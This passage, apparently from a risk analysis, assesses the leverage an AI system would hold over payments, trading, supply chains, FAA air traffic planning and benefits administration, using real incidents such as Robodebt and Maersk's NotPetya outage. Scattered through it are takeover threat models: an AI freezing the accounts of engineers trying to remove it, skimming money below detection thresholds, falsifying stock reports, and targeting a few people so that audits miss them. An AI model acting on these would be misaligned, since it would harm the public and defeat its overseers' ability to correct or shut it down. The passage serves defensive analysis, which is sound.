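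The Irish economy kept going, so a modern country could probably survive a payments failure for longer than the technology suggests. But the fallback relied on conditions that are now less common:

- Most people no longer carry a chequebook. Cash made up 9 per cent of payments in Britain in 2024, though people in the euro area still used it for about half of their purchases in shops.
- A supermarket or an online shop does not know its customers as a village publican did. It also can't easily change its tills and ordering software to accept written promises.
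- Everyone in Ireland expected the banks to reopen with their records intact. A cheque would have been worth much less if people had feared that the accounts behind it were gone or false.
- Some smaller banks stayed open, and cash kept circulating.

Small towns might manage with cash and local credit for several weeks. Large cities would probably have more trouble, especially with rent, wages and wholesale food. Governments could help by guaranteeing that banks will honour reasonable promises to pay, as long as there are trustworthy records of what people owned beforehand. Many US banks store a protected copy of customers' account data each night through an industry scheme called Sheltered Harbor. If the AI system could not alter it, this copy would be more useful after an AI failure than a faster emergency channel.

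### What money would buy an AI system

An AI system that controls money can hire a technician for work it cannot do itself, such as repairing a server, and the technician need not know who is paying. It can also rent computers. If one AI chip costs $3 an hour, $1 million rents 38 of them for a year, enough to run many copies of a model but far too few to train a leading one. The system can also buy advertising, fund political campaigns or bribe an official.

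Banks normally open accounts only for people or organisations whose identity they have checked, so an AI system would have to use its employer's account or find a person to hold one for it. Transaction limits would slow theft but not prevent it. A system that took €5,000 a day would have €1.8 million after a year if nobody noticed, and 1,000 copies in different firms could take €5 million in a day.

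Banks can also freeze money if they act before it leaves the banking system. In February 2016, thieves used the Bangladesh central bank's credentials to request transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. Banks blocked or recovered most of it, but $81 million reached the Philippines, where much of it disappeared through casinos. Cryptocurrency is harder to freeze, because people can hold it without a bank. Thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and two months later its chief executive said less than 4 per cent had been frozen.

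Freezing accounts may be a more effective way to misuse a payments role than stealing. In February 2022, Canadian banks used emergency powers to freeze more than 200 accounts connected with protests that had blocked roads and border crossings. An AI system that screens payments could freeze particular people's accounts by labelling their transfers suspicious. If it targeted the engineers or officials trying to remove it, they might spend days trying to pay for a hotel or a train ticket. The freezes could look like ordinary false alarms, which fraud software already produces in large numbers.

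### Agents that advise and agents that pay

Financial firms use AI widely but seldom let it make final decisions. In a November 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 75 per cent of British financial firms said they used AI. Just over half of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. The survey predates most of today's agents. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI.

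Consumers' assistants mostly give advice as well. According to Gulf News, a Moody's Ratings report says digital forms of cash could turn agents that recommend actions into ones that "initiate payments, move liquidity, post collateral and settle obligations." Moody's expects spending limits, compliance checks and human overrides to restrict these agents. The change has begun in shopping. In September 2025 OpenAI let American ChatGPT users buy from some sellers inside the chatbot, provided they confirmed each purchase. That month Google published a payment protocol that lets people authorise an agent in advance to buy something within set limits.

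An agent that only recommends payments has less leverage than one that can make them, because a person can refuse. But its recommendations can still move a lot of money if many people follow them. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023 after investors and company founders urged one another to leave. They were trying to withdraw another $100 billion the next day when regulators closed the bank. An assistant that advised thousands of company treasurers could start a similar run even if it had no permission to make payments.

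If an agent moves money wrongly, it may be hard to say who is responsible. The FCA's Mills Review (2026), quoted by Reed and colleagues, warns that regulators may be unable to identify a responsible party when AI makes the decisions. T.J. Marlin, who runs a company that sells AI safeguards, told Scripps News that any AI handling money needs clear limits, a way to stop it and a record of what it did. Knight had records and a limit, but the limit didn't stop the trading.

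### When similar agents act alike

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also said that trading systems might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. Such a system would be misaligned even though its owner had asked only for profit.

A simple model shows why having more agents does not solve the problem. Suppose there are *N* agents, each has a probability *p* of selling on a given day, and the correlation between any two agents' decisions is *r*. The share of agents that sell will typically differ from *p* by about:

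√(*p* × (1 − *p*) × ((1 − *r*) / *N* + *r*))

If 1,000 agents decide independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of selling on a given day, the share that sells usually stays within a percentage point or so of 10 per cent. If the correlation between their decisions is 0.3, the share typically differs from 10 per cent by about 16 percentage points, and adding another million agents barely reduces that difference. On most days few agents would sell, but on some days a large part of the market would.

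Nobody knows how correlated AI agents' trades really are, and some evidence suggests that the agents could make markets calmer. In a 2025 working paper for the Federal Reserve, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee gave language models a trading game that earlier researchers had used to study herding among people. The models relied more on their own information and copied others less than the human traders had. However, agents that don't copy one another may still sell together if they read the same news with the same model. In January 2026, a committee of British MPs called for AI-specific stress tests, which could measure this correlation before a crisis occurs.

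### Payments compared with trading

| Version of the role | Reach | Speed of effect | Replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments: recommends or prepares them | One customer, or very many who use the same assistant | Minutes to days, because people must approve | Good: people can do it themselves |
| Payments: screens them and freezes accounts | High: all of a bank's customers | Seconds to block; hours or days to serious harm | Fair: staff can review urgent cases but not all of them |
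| Payments: runs settlement or keeps account records | Very high: most wages, pensions and business payments | Hours for markets; days for most households | Fair while records are sound; very poor if nobody knows what people own |
| Trading: trades for one firm | The firm and, briefly, its markets | Seconds to minutes | Good: the firm can disconnect it but keeps most losses |
| Trading: trades for many firms with similar models | High: investors, pension funds and companies that need to borrow | Seconds for prices; weeks or more for jobs and pensions | Good if exchanges pause trading; poor for firms that have already failed |
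| Trading: sets collateral at a clearing house | High: brokers and all their customers | Minutes to hours | Fair: staff can override demands, but few markets have a second clearing house |

Payments give an AI system more leverage than trading does. Trading takes effect faster, but stock markets have often closed for a day without leaving people short of food. Few households could go several weeks without wages or a way to pay for food. The most dangerous payments role is keeping the account records. The Irish example suggests that people could cope longer with almost any other payments failure than with the loss of those records.

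## Logistics, supply chains and air traffic planning

An AI system that decided what shops order, or where ships and trucks go, could leave whole regions short of food, medicine or spare parts. Shortages usually take days or weeks to develop because shops, hospitals and factories hold stock, so people have more time to respond than in a blackout or a telephone outage.

### The decisions that move goods

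Suppose a supermarket chain sells rice. Its software forecasts each shop's sales from past sales, the season and any planned discounts. It then orders more when a shop's stock falls to a set level, called the reorder point:

reorder point = daily sales × delivery time in days + safety stock

A shop that sells 40 bags of rice a day, waits three days for delivery and keeps 60 bags in reserve orders more when it has 180 left. If the chain's shops order 10,000 bags and the warehouse has only 8,000, someone must decide which shops get less (allocation). Planners must also choose trucks, loading times and, for imported rice, ships.

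Large retailers handed routine forecasting and ordering to software decades ago. That software mostly used fixed rules and statistical models. Software also assigns much of the work in big warehouses. In 2025 Amazon said it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot and had built an AI model to direct the robots' movements. Shipping and trucking firms generally use software to propose schedules, which planners can change.

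People still usually choose suppliers and settle disputes over scarce goods, but AI is starting to do some of this. In 2021 Walmart tested a chatbot that negotiated terms with smaller suppliers, and it reached agreement with roughly two-thirds of them.

An AI system that forecasts demand could disrupt suppliers, because a small change in a forecast can cause a large swing in orders. Suppose a shop sells 100 bags a day and aims to hold ten days of stock. If the forecast rises by 10 per cent, the shop needs 110 bags to replace the next day's sales and another 100 to raise its stock from 1,000 to 1,100. Its order jumps from 100 bags to 210, then falls to 110 the following day. If thousands of shops use the same forecast, their supplier gets all the extra orders at once.

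### How long stocks last

Let *D* be the number of days a shop's stock would last at normal sales if nothing arrived. Let *b* be what customers now buy and *a* what now arrives, both as a share of normal. If *b* is greater than *a*, the shop runs out after this many days:

*D* / (*b* − *a*)

| Situation | Calculation | Days until the shop runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days of stock; deliveries stop | 10 / (1 − 0) | 10 |
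| Ten days of stock; deliveries fall by 30 per cent | 10 / (1 − 0.7) | About 33 |
| The same fall, but worried customers buy 50 per cent more | 10 / (1.5 − 0.7) | 12.5 |
| Two days of fresh food; deliveries fall by 30 per cent | 2 / (1 − 0.7) | About 7 |
| Two days of fresh food; deliveries stop | 2 / (1 − 0) | 2 |

Relying on a single supplier also shortens the time before stock runs out. If a shop has ten days of bread in stock and its only bakery stops delivering, the stock lasts ten days. With three bakeries each providing a third of the bread, the same stock would last 30 days after one stopped, or longer if the other two baked more.

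Factories are more fragile because running out of a single part can stop production. In February 1997 a fire destroyed the factory that made nearly all of Toyota's supply of one brake valve. Toyota held very little stock of the valve, and most of its Japanese assembly lines soon stopped. Dozens of other companies improvised ways to make it, and the lines were running again within about a week. Medicines can take much longer to replace. In September 2024 a hurricane flooded a North Carolina plant that made about 60 per cent of US hospitals' intravenous fluids, and some hospitals postponed operations.

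A slow effect gives people time to respond, but it can also be hard to notice. If deliveries are 30 per cent too small, the shop in the second row of the table still has seven days of stock after ten days. After 23 days it has about three, so if deliveries then stop altogether, it runs out in about three days instead of ten. A misaligned system that managed orders could reduce stocks like this while reporting that they were normal, so shops and hospitals need people to occasionally count what is on the shelves.

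### Maersk, June 2017

On 27 June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread around the world through tampered updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. Maersk, the Danish company that ran the world's largest container shipping line, had to shut down systems at its shipping, port and freight-forwarding businesses, according to iTnews' *Maersk's NotPetya losses could hit $378 million*. Its ships could still sail, but some ports no longer had the records showing what was in each container and where it should go. The largest cargo terminal in Los Angeles closed, and Computer Weekly reports congestion at Maersk ports in Denmark, India, Spain, the United States and the Netherlands.

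*Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) reports that Maersk staff kept cargo moving with Twitter, WhatsApp and Post-it notes. Jim Hagemann Snabe, Maersk's chairman at the time, later said that volume had fallen by only 20 per cent and that people had handled the other 80 per cent manually, according to Ti Insight. If the shortfall were spread evenly, an importer with ten days of stock would last 50 days, but in practice one importer might have received everything and another nothing.

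Accounts differ on how long the recovery took. According to iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*, Snabe said that Maersk installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, and that this work would normally take six months. Maersk's interim report says recovery took until 9 July, or 12 days. Deloitte, a consultancy that helped with the rebuilding, says the joint team grew to more than 130 people over "days and weeks". Maersk probably got its main systems working in ten days and made less urgent repairs afterwards. The company first estimated the cost at $200 million to $300 million and later raised the lower figure to $250 million, according to *World's biggest shipping company counts cost of cyberattack* (2017).

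Maersk's experience is encouraging, even though Snabe was speaking at Davos and had reason to praise his staff. People who knew the business could run much of it without computers for more than a week. But they had advantages they might lack if many AI systems defected at once. Their screens had gone black, so they knew not to rely on them. Phones and messaging apps still worked, and most rival shipping lines could still carry cargo.

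### Shops and suppliers in 2025

United Natural Foods (UNFI), the main distributor for the American grocery chain Whole Foods, discovered an intrusion on 5 June 2025 and shut down its entire network. CyberScoop reports that some Whole Foods shops had empty shelves and freezers. In mid-July, UNFI's chief executive said its distribution centres were "very close" to their earlier performance, according to Modern Distribution Management's *UNFI Says Cyberattack Cost is up to $400M in Sales*. UNFI put its lost sales at $350 million to $400 million.

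Most Whole Foods customers could presumably buy food somewhere else. The same failure would be more serious in a town with one grocery shop.

The attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) that year did more damage to suppliers. It halted the British carmaker's production for five weeks from 1 September and affected about 5,000 businesses, according to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025). The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body that assesses such attacks, estimated the cost to Britain at £1.9 billion and did not expect a full recovery until January 2026. ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack* gives the range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion.

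Suppliers lost orders and had to wait for money that JLR already owed them. More than three weeks into the shutdown, JLR said in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) that it had restored enough invoicing capacity to start clearing a backlog of payments. The Independent's *Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack the costliest in UK history* (2025) reports that many suppliers warned they could collapse without financial help or a quick restart.

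An AI system that placed orders and approved invoices for a large buyer could cause lasting damage by delaying both, and each delay might look like an ordinary administrative problem. A firm that makes parts for one carmaker and has four weeks of wages in the bank is in trouble after four weeks without payment, even if its machines work perfectly. If it closes, its workers find other jobs, and the carmaker can't restart production without finding another source of parts.

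### SMART, an AI planning tool for US airspace

Air traffic planning is also a form of logistics, and it is an unusually well-documented example of people starting to delegate work to AI. In June 2026 the FAA gave Air Space Intelligence, a Boston software company, a 12-year, $875 million contract for two connected systems. One is a new data system for the command centre that manages US air traffic. The other, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), uses about 200 data sources, including weather, flight plans and controller staffing, to predict congestion and recommend changes to schedules and routes.

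The FAA began limited use of SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 12 November that SMART covered all 22 en route centres, which direct flights between airports. FAA specialists in Washington review each recommendation and forward it to the command centre in Virginia. The command centre sends it to local facilities, whose managers decide whether to use it. Controllers are still responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The FAA said SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes each.

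The company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, says that "the machine never makes a decision", according to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI".

Members of Congress have mostly questioned how the FAA tested the tool. On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the agency to pause it. According to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, they had heard that some frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation. The FAA did not answer their questions about testing and training when it announced the national expansion on 10 November, only 50 days after the launch.

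Two weeks later, 24 House Democrats called SMART "largely untested" and asked what backups the FAA had if it failed. They also cited reports of retaliation against employees who had raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers. It has ruled out SMART as a cause of the nationwide ground stop on 13 November.

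The lawmakers' letters show that the FAA had not satisfied Congress, but they don't show that SMART is unsafe. Dave Riley, a retired controller, doubts that SMART will achieve as much as the FAA hopes, but he also dismisses fears of it going rogue because controllers will still keep aircraft apart. He is probably right about the current version, since a forecasting model that can only suggest a later departure has little leverage.

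### How advice becomes control

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) distinguishes automation that gathers information, automation that chooses an action and automation that carries it out. SMART gathers information and proposes actions, while people choose and carry them out. That division could disappear in practice without anyone formally giving SMART more authority.

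How closely staff can review SMART's recommendations depends on how many there are. Rerouting 180 flights in 50 days is fewer than four a day, so staff can examine each one closely. But the FAA handles about 44,000 flights a day, and if SMART proposed changes to 5 per cent of them, staff would have 2,200 recommendations to review. At two minutes each, every stage of review would take 73 hours of work a day. Ten people could do that, but nobody can check 200 sources of data in two minutes. Shepardson reports in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* that the FAA plans to use SMART for more tasks, starting with rescheduling flights cancelled because of bad weather, and may go on to use it to coordinate schedules and flight paths before departure.

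Reviewers also need a second source of information, as the Ohio control room did in 2003. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) says that controllers often have to consult numerous screens and spreadsheets, and that the new systems will put all critical data on one platform. This should make planning easier, but if that platform leaves out a storm or exaggerates a queue, a manager who sees nothing else will probably approve the wrong plan. The National Research Council found that controllers solve problems well when they have accurate information but tend to miss rare, unexpected events. A misaligned system that gave one bad recommendation in a thousand would exploit that weakness.

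If an agency cuts staff because software has made planning more efficient, it also weakens its fallback, just as a power company does by cutting repair crews. The FAA has cut its target for fully certified controllers from 14,633 to 12,563, according to AVweb's *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target*. The agency attributes the cut to forecast demand and a review of its staffing models, so this is not evidence that SMART is replacing anyone.

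People sometimes have good reason to give a machine's advice priority. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that issues instructions to climb or descend, and pilots at times follow these over a controller's instructions, as the International Federation of Airworthiness explains. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed the controller instead of the system's opposite instruction. The system has priority because it can detect a conflict sooner than a controller when only seconds remain. SMART plans hours or days ahead, so speed doesn't justify giving it the same priority.

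To judge whether SMART had gained control, the FAA could mix harmful recommendations into simulator exercises and count how many the reviewers catch. The proportion of recommendations that managers accept would not show this, because they should accept most of a good tool's advice. The FAA could also have staff plan a day's traffic without SMART every few months. If they couldn't do it, SMART would control planning, whatever its official role.

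### Diverting goods and favouring buyers

Diverting goods is the simplest way to steer a supply chain, but it is easy to discover. Someone has to unload a diverted delivery of servers, and the customer who paid for it will ask where it is. Small diversions are easier to hide. US retailers lost about 1.6 per cent of sales in 2022 to theft, damage and errors, so losing another 0.1 per cent of sales might not attract attention. Even then, the AI system would need a person or a robot to collect the goods.

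Favouring some buyers is harder to detect, especially during a shortage, when some buyers have to wait anyway. Suppose ten hospitals each order ten generators and the supplier has 60, enough for six each. If an AI system gives one hospital ten and another two, the second hospital knows only that it received fewer than it ordered. It would have to compare deliveries with the other hospitals to learn that it was treated differently. A health ministry could make that comparison routinely, but it would need to get the figures from the hospitals rather than from the supplier's AI system.

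Without diverting any supplies, an AI system can also learn from orders which hospital is short of saline, which telephone company lacks spare batteries and which army unit is buying winter clothing. Misuse of this information is hard to notice because every delivery still arrives as expected. If AI systems in other roles were cooperating with this one, they could use the information to judge when people were least able to respond.

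People are good at finding other routes once they know something is wrong. When attacks on ships made the Red Sea dangerous in late 2023, many shipping lines sent their vessels around southern Africa. This added about ten days to a typical voyage between Asia and Europe and raised costs, but goods kept arriving. Rerouting is harder if several carriers depend on the same AI model, or if an electricity failure also stops the ports and refrigerated warehouses, and it may be impossible for a medicine that only one factory makes.

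### Leverage over goods and flights

The ratings in this table assume that telephones and electricity still work.

| Version of the role | Reach | Speed of effect | Replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts and orders for a large retailer or distributor | High: thousands of shops and their suppliers | Days for fresh food; weeks for most other goods | Good for orders, which staff can place by phone; poor for suppliers that have closed |
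| Allocates scarce medicines or spare parts | Varies: few people for most goods, very many for a few | Days to weeks if stocks are low | Fair: people can take over allocation, but may have no other supplier |
| Schedules a major shipping line and its ports | High: customers in many countries | Hours at the ports; days or weeks in shops | Fair to good: manual work and rival carriers can move most cargo |
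| Recommends changes to US flights | High if managers follow it routinely: most air travellers | Minutes to hours, mainly as delays | Good while staff can still plan without it |

Logistics gives an AI system less leverage than electricity or telecommunications because people usually have days to find the problem and arrange an alternative. The main exceptions are essential goods with small stocks and a single supplier. An AI system that allocated a medicine like this could do more harm than one that scheduled a fleet of container ships.

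## Benefits, tax and identity administration

Someone who receives the wrong tax bill usually has to pay it or prove that it is wrong, because courts and other agencies treat an official decision as valid until someone overturns it. An AI system that makes these decisions, or keeps the records behind them, could do great harm while offices stayed open and letters looked normal.

### Official decisions and official records

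If a customer disputes a $500 debt to a shop, the shop has to take her to court to get the money. A tax or benefits agency can often collect first, by keeping her tax refund or reducing her next benefit payment, and leave her to challenge the debt afterwards. She may also have little time to do so. In Germany, people usually have one month to object to an official decision, after which it generally stands even if it was wrong.

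Banks, employers and courts rely on public registers to establish who a person is, what she owns and what the state owes her, so a change to an official record can affect how all of them treat her. In April 2025 the US government listed more than 6,000 living immigrants as dead in a Social Security database, which made it hard for them to work legally or use a bank. An AI system with permission to edit that database could do the same without access to any bank's or employer's systems.

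Keeping a national identity register is like running a company's login service, except that citizens have no other provider for documents such as birth certificates. Luttwak argues that coup plotters have reason to keep the state's machinery intact, because officials go on carrying out orders that come through it. A misaligned AI system would have the same reason to keep it intact.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

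Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money, much of it not owed, from hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits. It used simple arithmetic, not AI. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an official inquiry, found that the method was inaccurate and unlawful.

Australians on benefits who have irregular work must report their earnings every fortnight, and those earnings determine their benefit for that fortnight. Robodebt's software took each person's annual pay from tax office data, divided it by 26, assumed that they had earned that amount every fortnight, and compared it with what they had reported.

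Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. In the other half she earns nothing and claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. Her annual pay is A$26,000, so the software assumes she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (an illustrative rule), the software works out that she was entitled to only:

600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$150

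It concludes that the agency overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and demands A$5,850, plus a 10 per cent "recovery fee", although she reported everything correctly. According to an expert's article on Austaxpolicy, an Australian tax policy site, averaging works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

Before Robodebt, officials occasionally used averaging, alongside other evidence that a person's income was steady. They also picked out the most suspicious cases and reviewed them by hand, often asking the employer for details. Robodebt instead left recipients to disprove the software's figure, for income as far back as 2010 (Kyrou 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*). If a recipient did not reply, or the agency did not accept their explanation, the agency recorded a debt. It could then cut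 their benefits, take their tax refund or send debt collectors.

### Why it lasted more than four years

The department that ran the scheme had evidence against it from the start. In 2014 its own analysis found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from those staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Government lawyers advised that year that the method was inconsistent with the law. Officials then removed the references to averaging from the proposal, and the version that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 included a claim that the way overpayments were calculated would not change.

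By the end of 2016 journalists and recipients were heavily criticising the scheme. The department paused it in January 2017 to make improvements, but resumed it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded in April that it was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled a second department in 2015, while the cabinet proposal was being prepared. It found that four other people it investigated had not acted corruptly.

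Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal. Between 2016 and 2022 it made 431 decisions that questioned the use of averaging, and about 114 that accepted it. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, and the department did not appeal the adverse ones or tell the tribunal about them in later cases. Kyrou quotes a May 2018 recommendation not to appeal one decision because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Recipients who won escaped their own debts, but the software kept producing debts for other people.

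The scheme ended after recipients took the government to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior lawyer, advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. In November the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone, and the court declared one woman's debt invalid. In 2020 the government cancelled all the debts based on averaging and promised refunds.

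Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, though ministers have since put the number of victims at more than half a million. Some went without food or died by suicide, according to AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, which puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. A court approved another A$475 million in compensation in June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments to people who asked for an individual assessment will start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the government abandoned the method.

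Robodebt lasted partly because ministers wanted the savings and officials protected it, and a misaligned AI system might not have such allies. But it could target so few people that random checks would probably miss them. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year and staff recheck 1,000 of them at random. If 1 per cent of all decisions are wrong, the staff should find about ten errors. If the only wrong decisions are 40 that the system made against people who might get in its way, such as judges, journalists or engineers, the staff have about a 4 per cent chance of rechecking any of them.

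### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Courts do not always correct such errors, even when people bring a case. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents on childcare benefits as fraudsters. It often demanded a whole year's benefit back because of a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. Software that scored applications for risk helped choose whom to check, and for a time it used nationality as a factor.

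Parents who appealed often lost, because the country's highest administrative court accepted until October 2019 that the law required full repayment. A parliamentary inquiry later blamed the courts, the tax authority and lawmakers. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but many parents were still waiting for compensation in 2025. Some had lost their homes, which a refund does not reverse.

### The Daejeon fire of September 2025

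On the evening of 26 September 2025, backup batteries caught fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon. The fire burned for about 22 hours and destroyed 96 computer systems. Staff shut down the centre's other systems to protect them.

Koreans lost access to the main website for official documents, digital identity cards, and online banking at the post office. The fire service could not locate emergency callers as precisely as usual, and bereaved families had to phone crematoria one by one to book a funeral. People used plastic identity cards and paper forms at local offices instead.

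The government restored several of the most important services within days of the fire, but took three months to restore everything. It first announced that 647 systems were down, but the software that held the full list was offline too, and two weeks later it corrected the number to 709. By then it had restored about 27 per cent of them. Nearly all were working by mid-November, and the last returned at the end of December.

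The fire destroyed a storage service that about 125,000 officials used for their working files, and some of its 858 terabytes of data was permanently lost. The government had no outside copy because it considered the service too large to back up. Final versions of many official documents survived in a separate system, and officials recovered other files from emails, printouts and their own computers.

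South Korea got through these three months without a collapse in public order or the food supply, so withholding administrative services does harm more slowly than a blackout. Stopping benefit payments would be far more serious, because many recipients have no savings. The fire also left the surviving records accurate, whereas a misaligned system might have falsified them.

### What governments let AI do

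Most governments use AI to advise staff and the public, or to choose cases for people to examine. In January 2026 Britain announced that Anthropic would help build an assistant for its main government website, starting with advice for job seekers. The US Internal Revenue Service introduced AI agents in late 2025 in offices that handle legal work and taxpayers' appeals, after losing about a quarter of its staff that year. Salesforce, which supplies the agents, said they would not make final decisions or pay out money.

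Since January 2026, Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has paid private companies in six states to use AI to screen requests for certain treatments. A clinician must review each refusal, but the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent.

The best-known case, and the most exaggerated, is Diella, an AI system that Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed as a minister in September 2025. He said it would gradually take over decisions on public contracts and make them completely free of corruption. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be adult citizens, and the official decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Diella had started that January as an assistant that helped people obtain documents on a government website, and there is good evidence that it did this work. By early 2026, however, the government had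 not shown a contract that Diella had awarded by itself. In December 2025 prosecutors had two heads of the agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest over allegations of rigged tenders. If Diella gained the announced powers, it or whoever controlled its instructions could steer public money to chosen companies.

Ordinary automation still causes errors like those of Robodebt. In 2025 Britain's tax authority suspended child benefit for about 23,500 families after comparing claims with travel records, many of which included a parent's departure but not the return. The same year, Australia's Ombudsman found that software had unlawfully cancelled 964 jobseekers' payments because nobody had updated it when the law changed. The Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules and a body to audit them. In March 2026 an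 Australian member of parliament was still calling for such a framework in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (Chaney, 2026).

Many agencies may also come to rely on the same few models. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to US federal agencies for a dollar. Removing a supplier takes time even when a president orders it. In February 2026, after a dispute over military uses, Donald Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models but gave some of them six months to do so.

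### States that no longer need people

AI systems could weaken people's control over the state even if no AI system defects. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve people partly because they need them. Citizens pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the army. A government that treats them badly enough risks losing revenue, facing strikes or being overthrown by its own soldiers. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more than elections, though it is easier to overlook because no state has ever been without it.

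AI could gradually remove a government's dependence on its citizens. If AI systems do most of the work in an economy, the government can fund itself by taxing the companies that own them. If they also staff the police and the army, fewer people are in a position to refuse an order. If they draft and interpret the laws, citizens may no longer be able to follow the rules they live under. Each step has an ordinary motive, such as lower costs, less corruption or keeping up with a rival country. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems for advice about what was possible.

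Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources and so need their citizens' taxes less. They add that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and supporting everyone who has lost work, would make people depend on the government more than it depends on them.

The comparison with oil is disputed. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011, using data going back to 1800, that oil and mineral wealth did not generally make countries less democratic. Michael Ross, also a political scientist, finds that oil has helped autocrats survive, but mainly since about 1980. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' money. But oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, so we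 can't learn from their history what happens when that need disappears too.

Other critics doubt that people would lose out if the AI systems were aligned. The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI systems to check one another and sees no reason for most of them to collude against humans, but part of the argument does not require collusion. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, makes the better objection that if each person had an AI system that faithfully served her and managed her property, it could warn her that she was losing influence and help her prevent it. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, replies that even faithful representatives might fail to stop an arms race or similar contest that no one can safely leave, though he is not certain. The outcome would also depend on whether ordinary people had such representatives before governments stopped needing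 those people.

People could respond to a sudden defection by switching off the misaligned systems. Gradual disempowerment can happen when every system does what its owner asked, so it isn't obvious which system to switch off, and the owners would object if anyone tried. Robodebt is more like gradual disempowerment than defection, because the software carried out a policy that powerful people wanted.

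The two dangers are still connected. A government that has replaced most of its staff with AI has also lost its human fallback, so a later defection would do more damage. Keeping enough people to run essential offices helps protect against both.

### Courts, elections, paper and refusal

Courts can stop an entire scheme, as the Robodebt litigation shows, but they need a case to decide. An agency can avoid a ruling by giving in to anyone who sues, and an AI system that handled disputes could do this routinely. Since 2024 Australia's new tribunal has had to publish significant decisions, and it can make agencies attend hearings. Kyrou, who led the tribunal's predecessor, believes these and related reforms would have led the tribunal to confront Robodebt by March 2017, though he acknowledges that a department might still settle a case to avoid a decision. The Royal Commission recommended that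 the benefits agency not collect a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows this. That rule would help the person even if the court was slow.

Elections are a weaker check when the harm falls on a minority. Australian voters re-elected the government in May 2019, while Robodebt was running, and Dutch voters returned the same prime minister two months after his cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. A later change of government led to a Royal Commission in Australia, but the scheme had already ended. An AI system that kept identity records might also be able to remove some voters from the electoral roll.

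Paper and offline copies protect the registers themselves. Estonia, which runs most of its public services online, keeps copies of its most important registers in a data centre in Luxembourg. Such copies help only if the AI system cannot alter them. Individuals can keep their own evidence, such as a title deed or birth certificate, but a court has to be willing to believe the paper over the database.

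Officials can also refuse to carry out a harmful decision. During Robodebt, some lawyers and frontline staff objected, but their superiors overruled or ignored them. Refusal works best when many people are needed to carry out a decision, and automation had removed most of those people from the process. An AI system that prepares each file could also prevent refusal by leaving out facts that would make an official hesitate.

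### How the administrative role rates

| Version of the role | Reach | Speed of effect | Replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises the public or summarises files for staff | High: everyone who relies on the advice or the summaries | Days to months, because people must act on it | Good while staff can still work from the original files |
| Chooses whom to audit or investigate | High, or a few well-chosen people | Weeks or months; may never attract notice | Good: staff can choose cases at random |
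| Awards public contracts | Moderate at first: bidders and the services they supply | Months | Good for new contracts; poor for those already signed |
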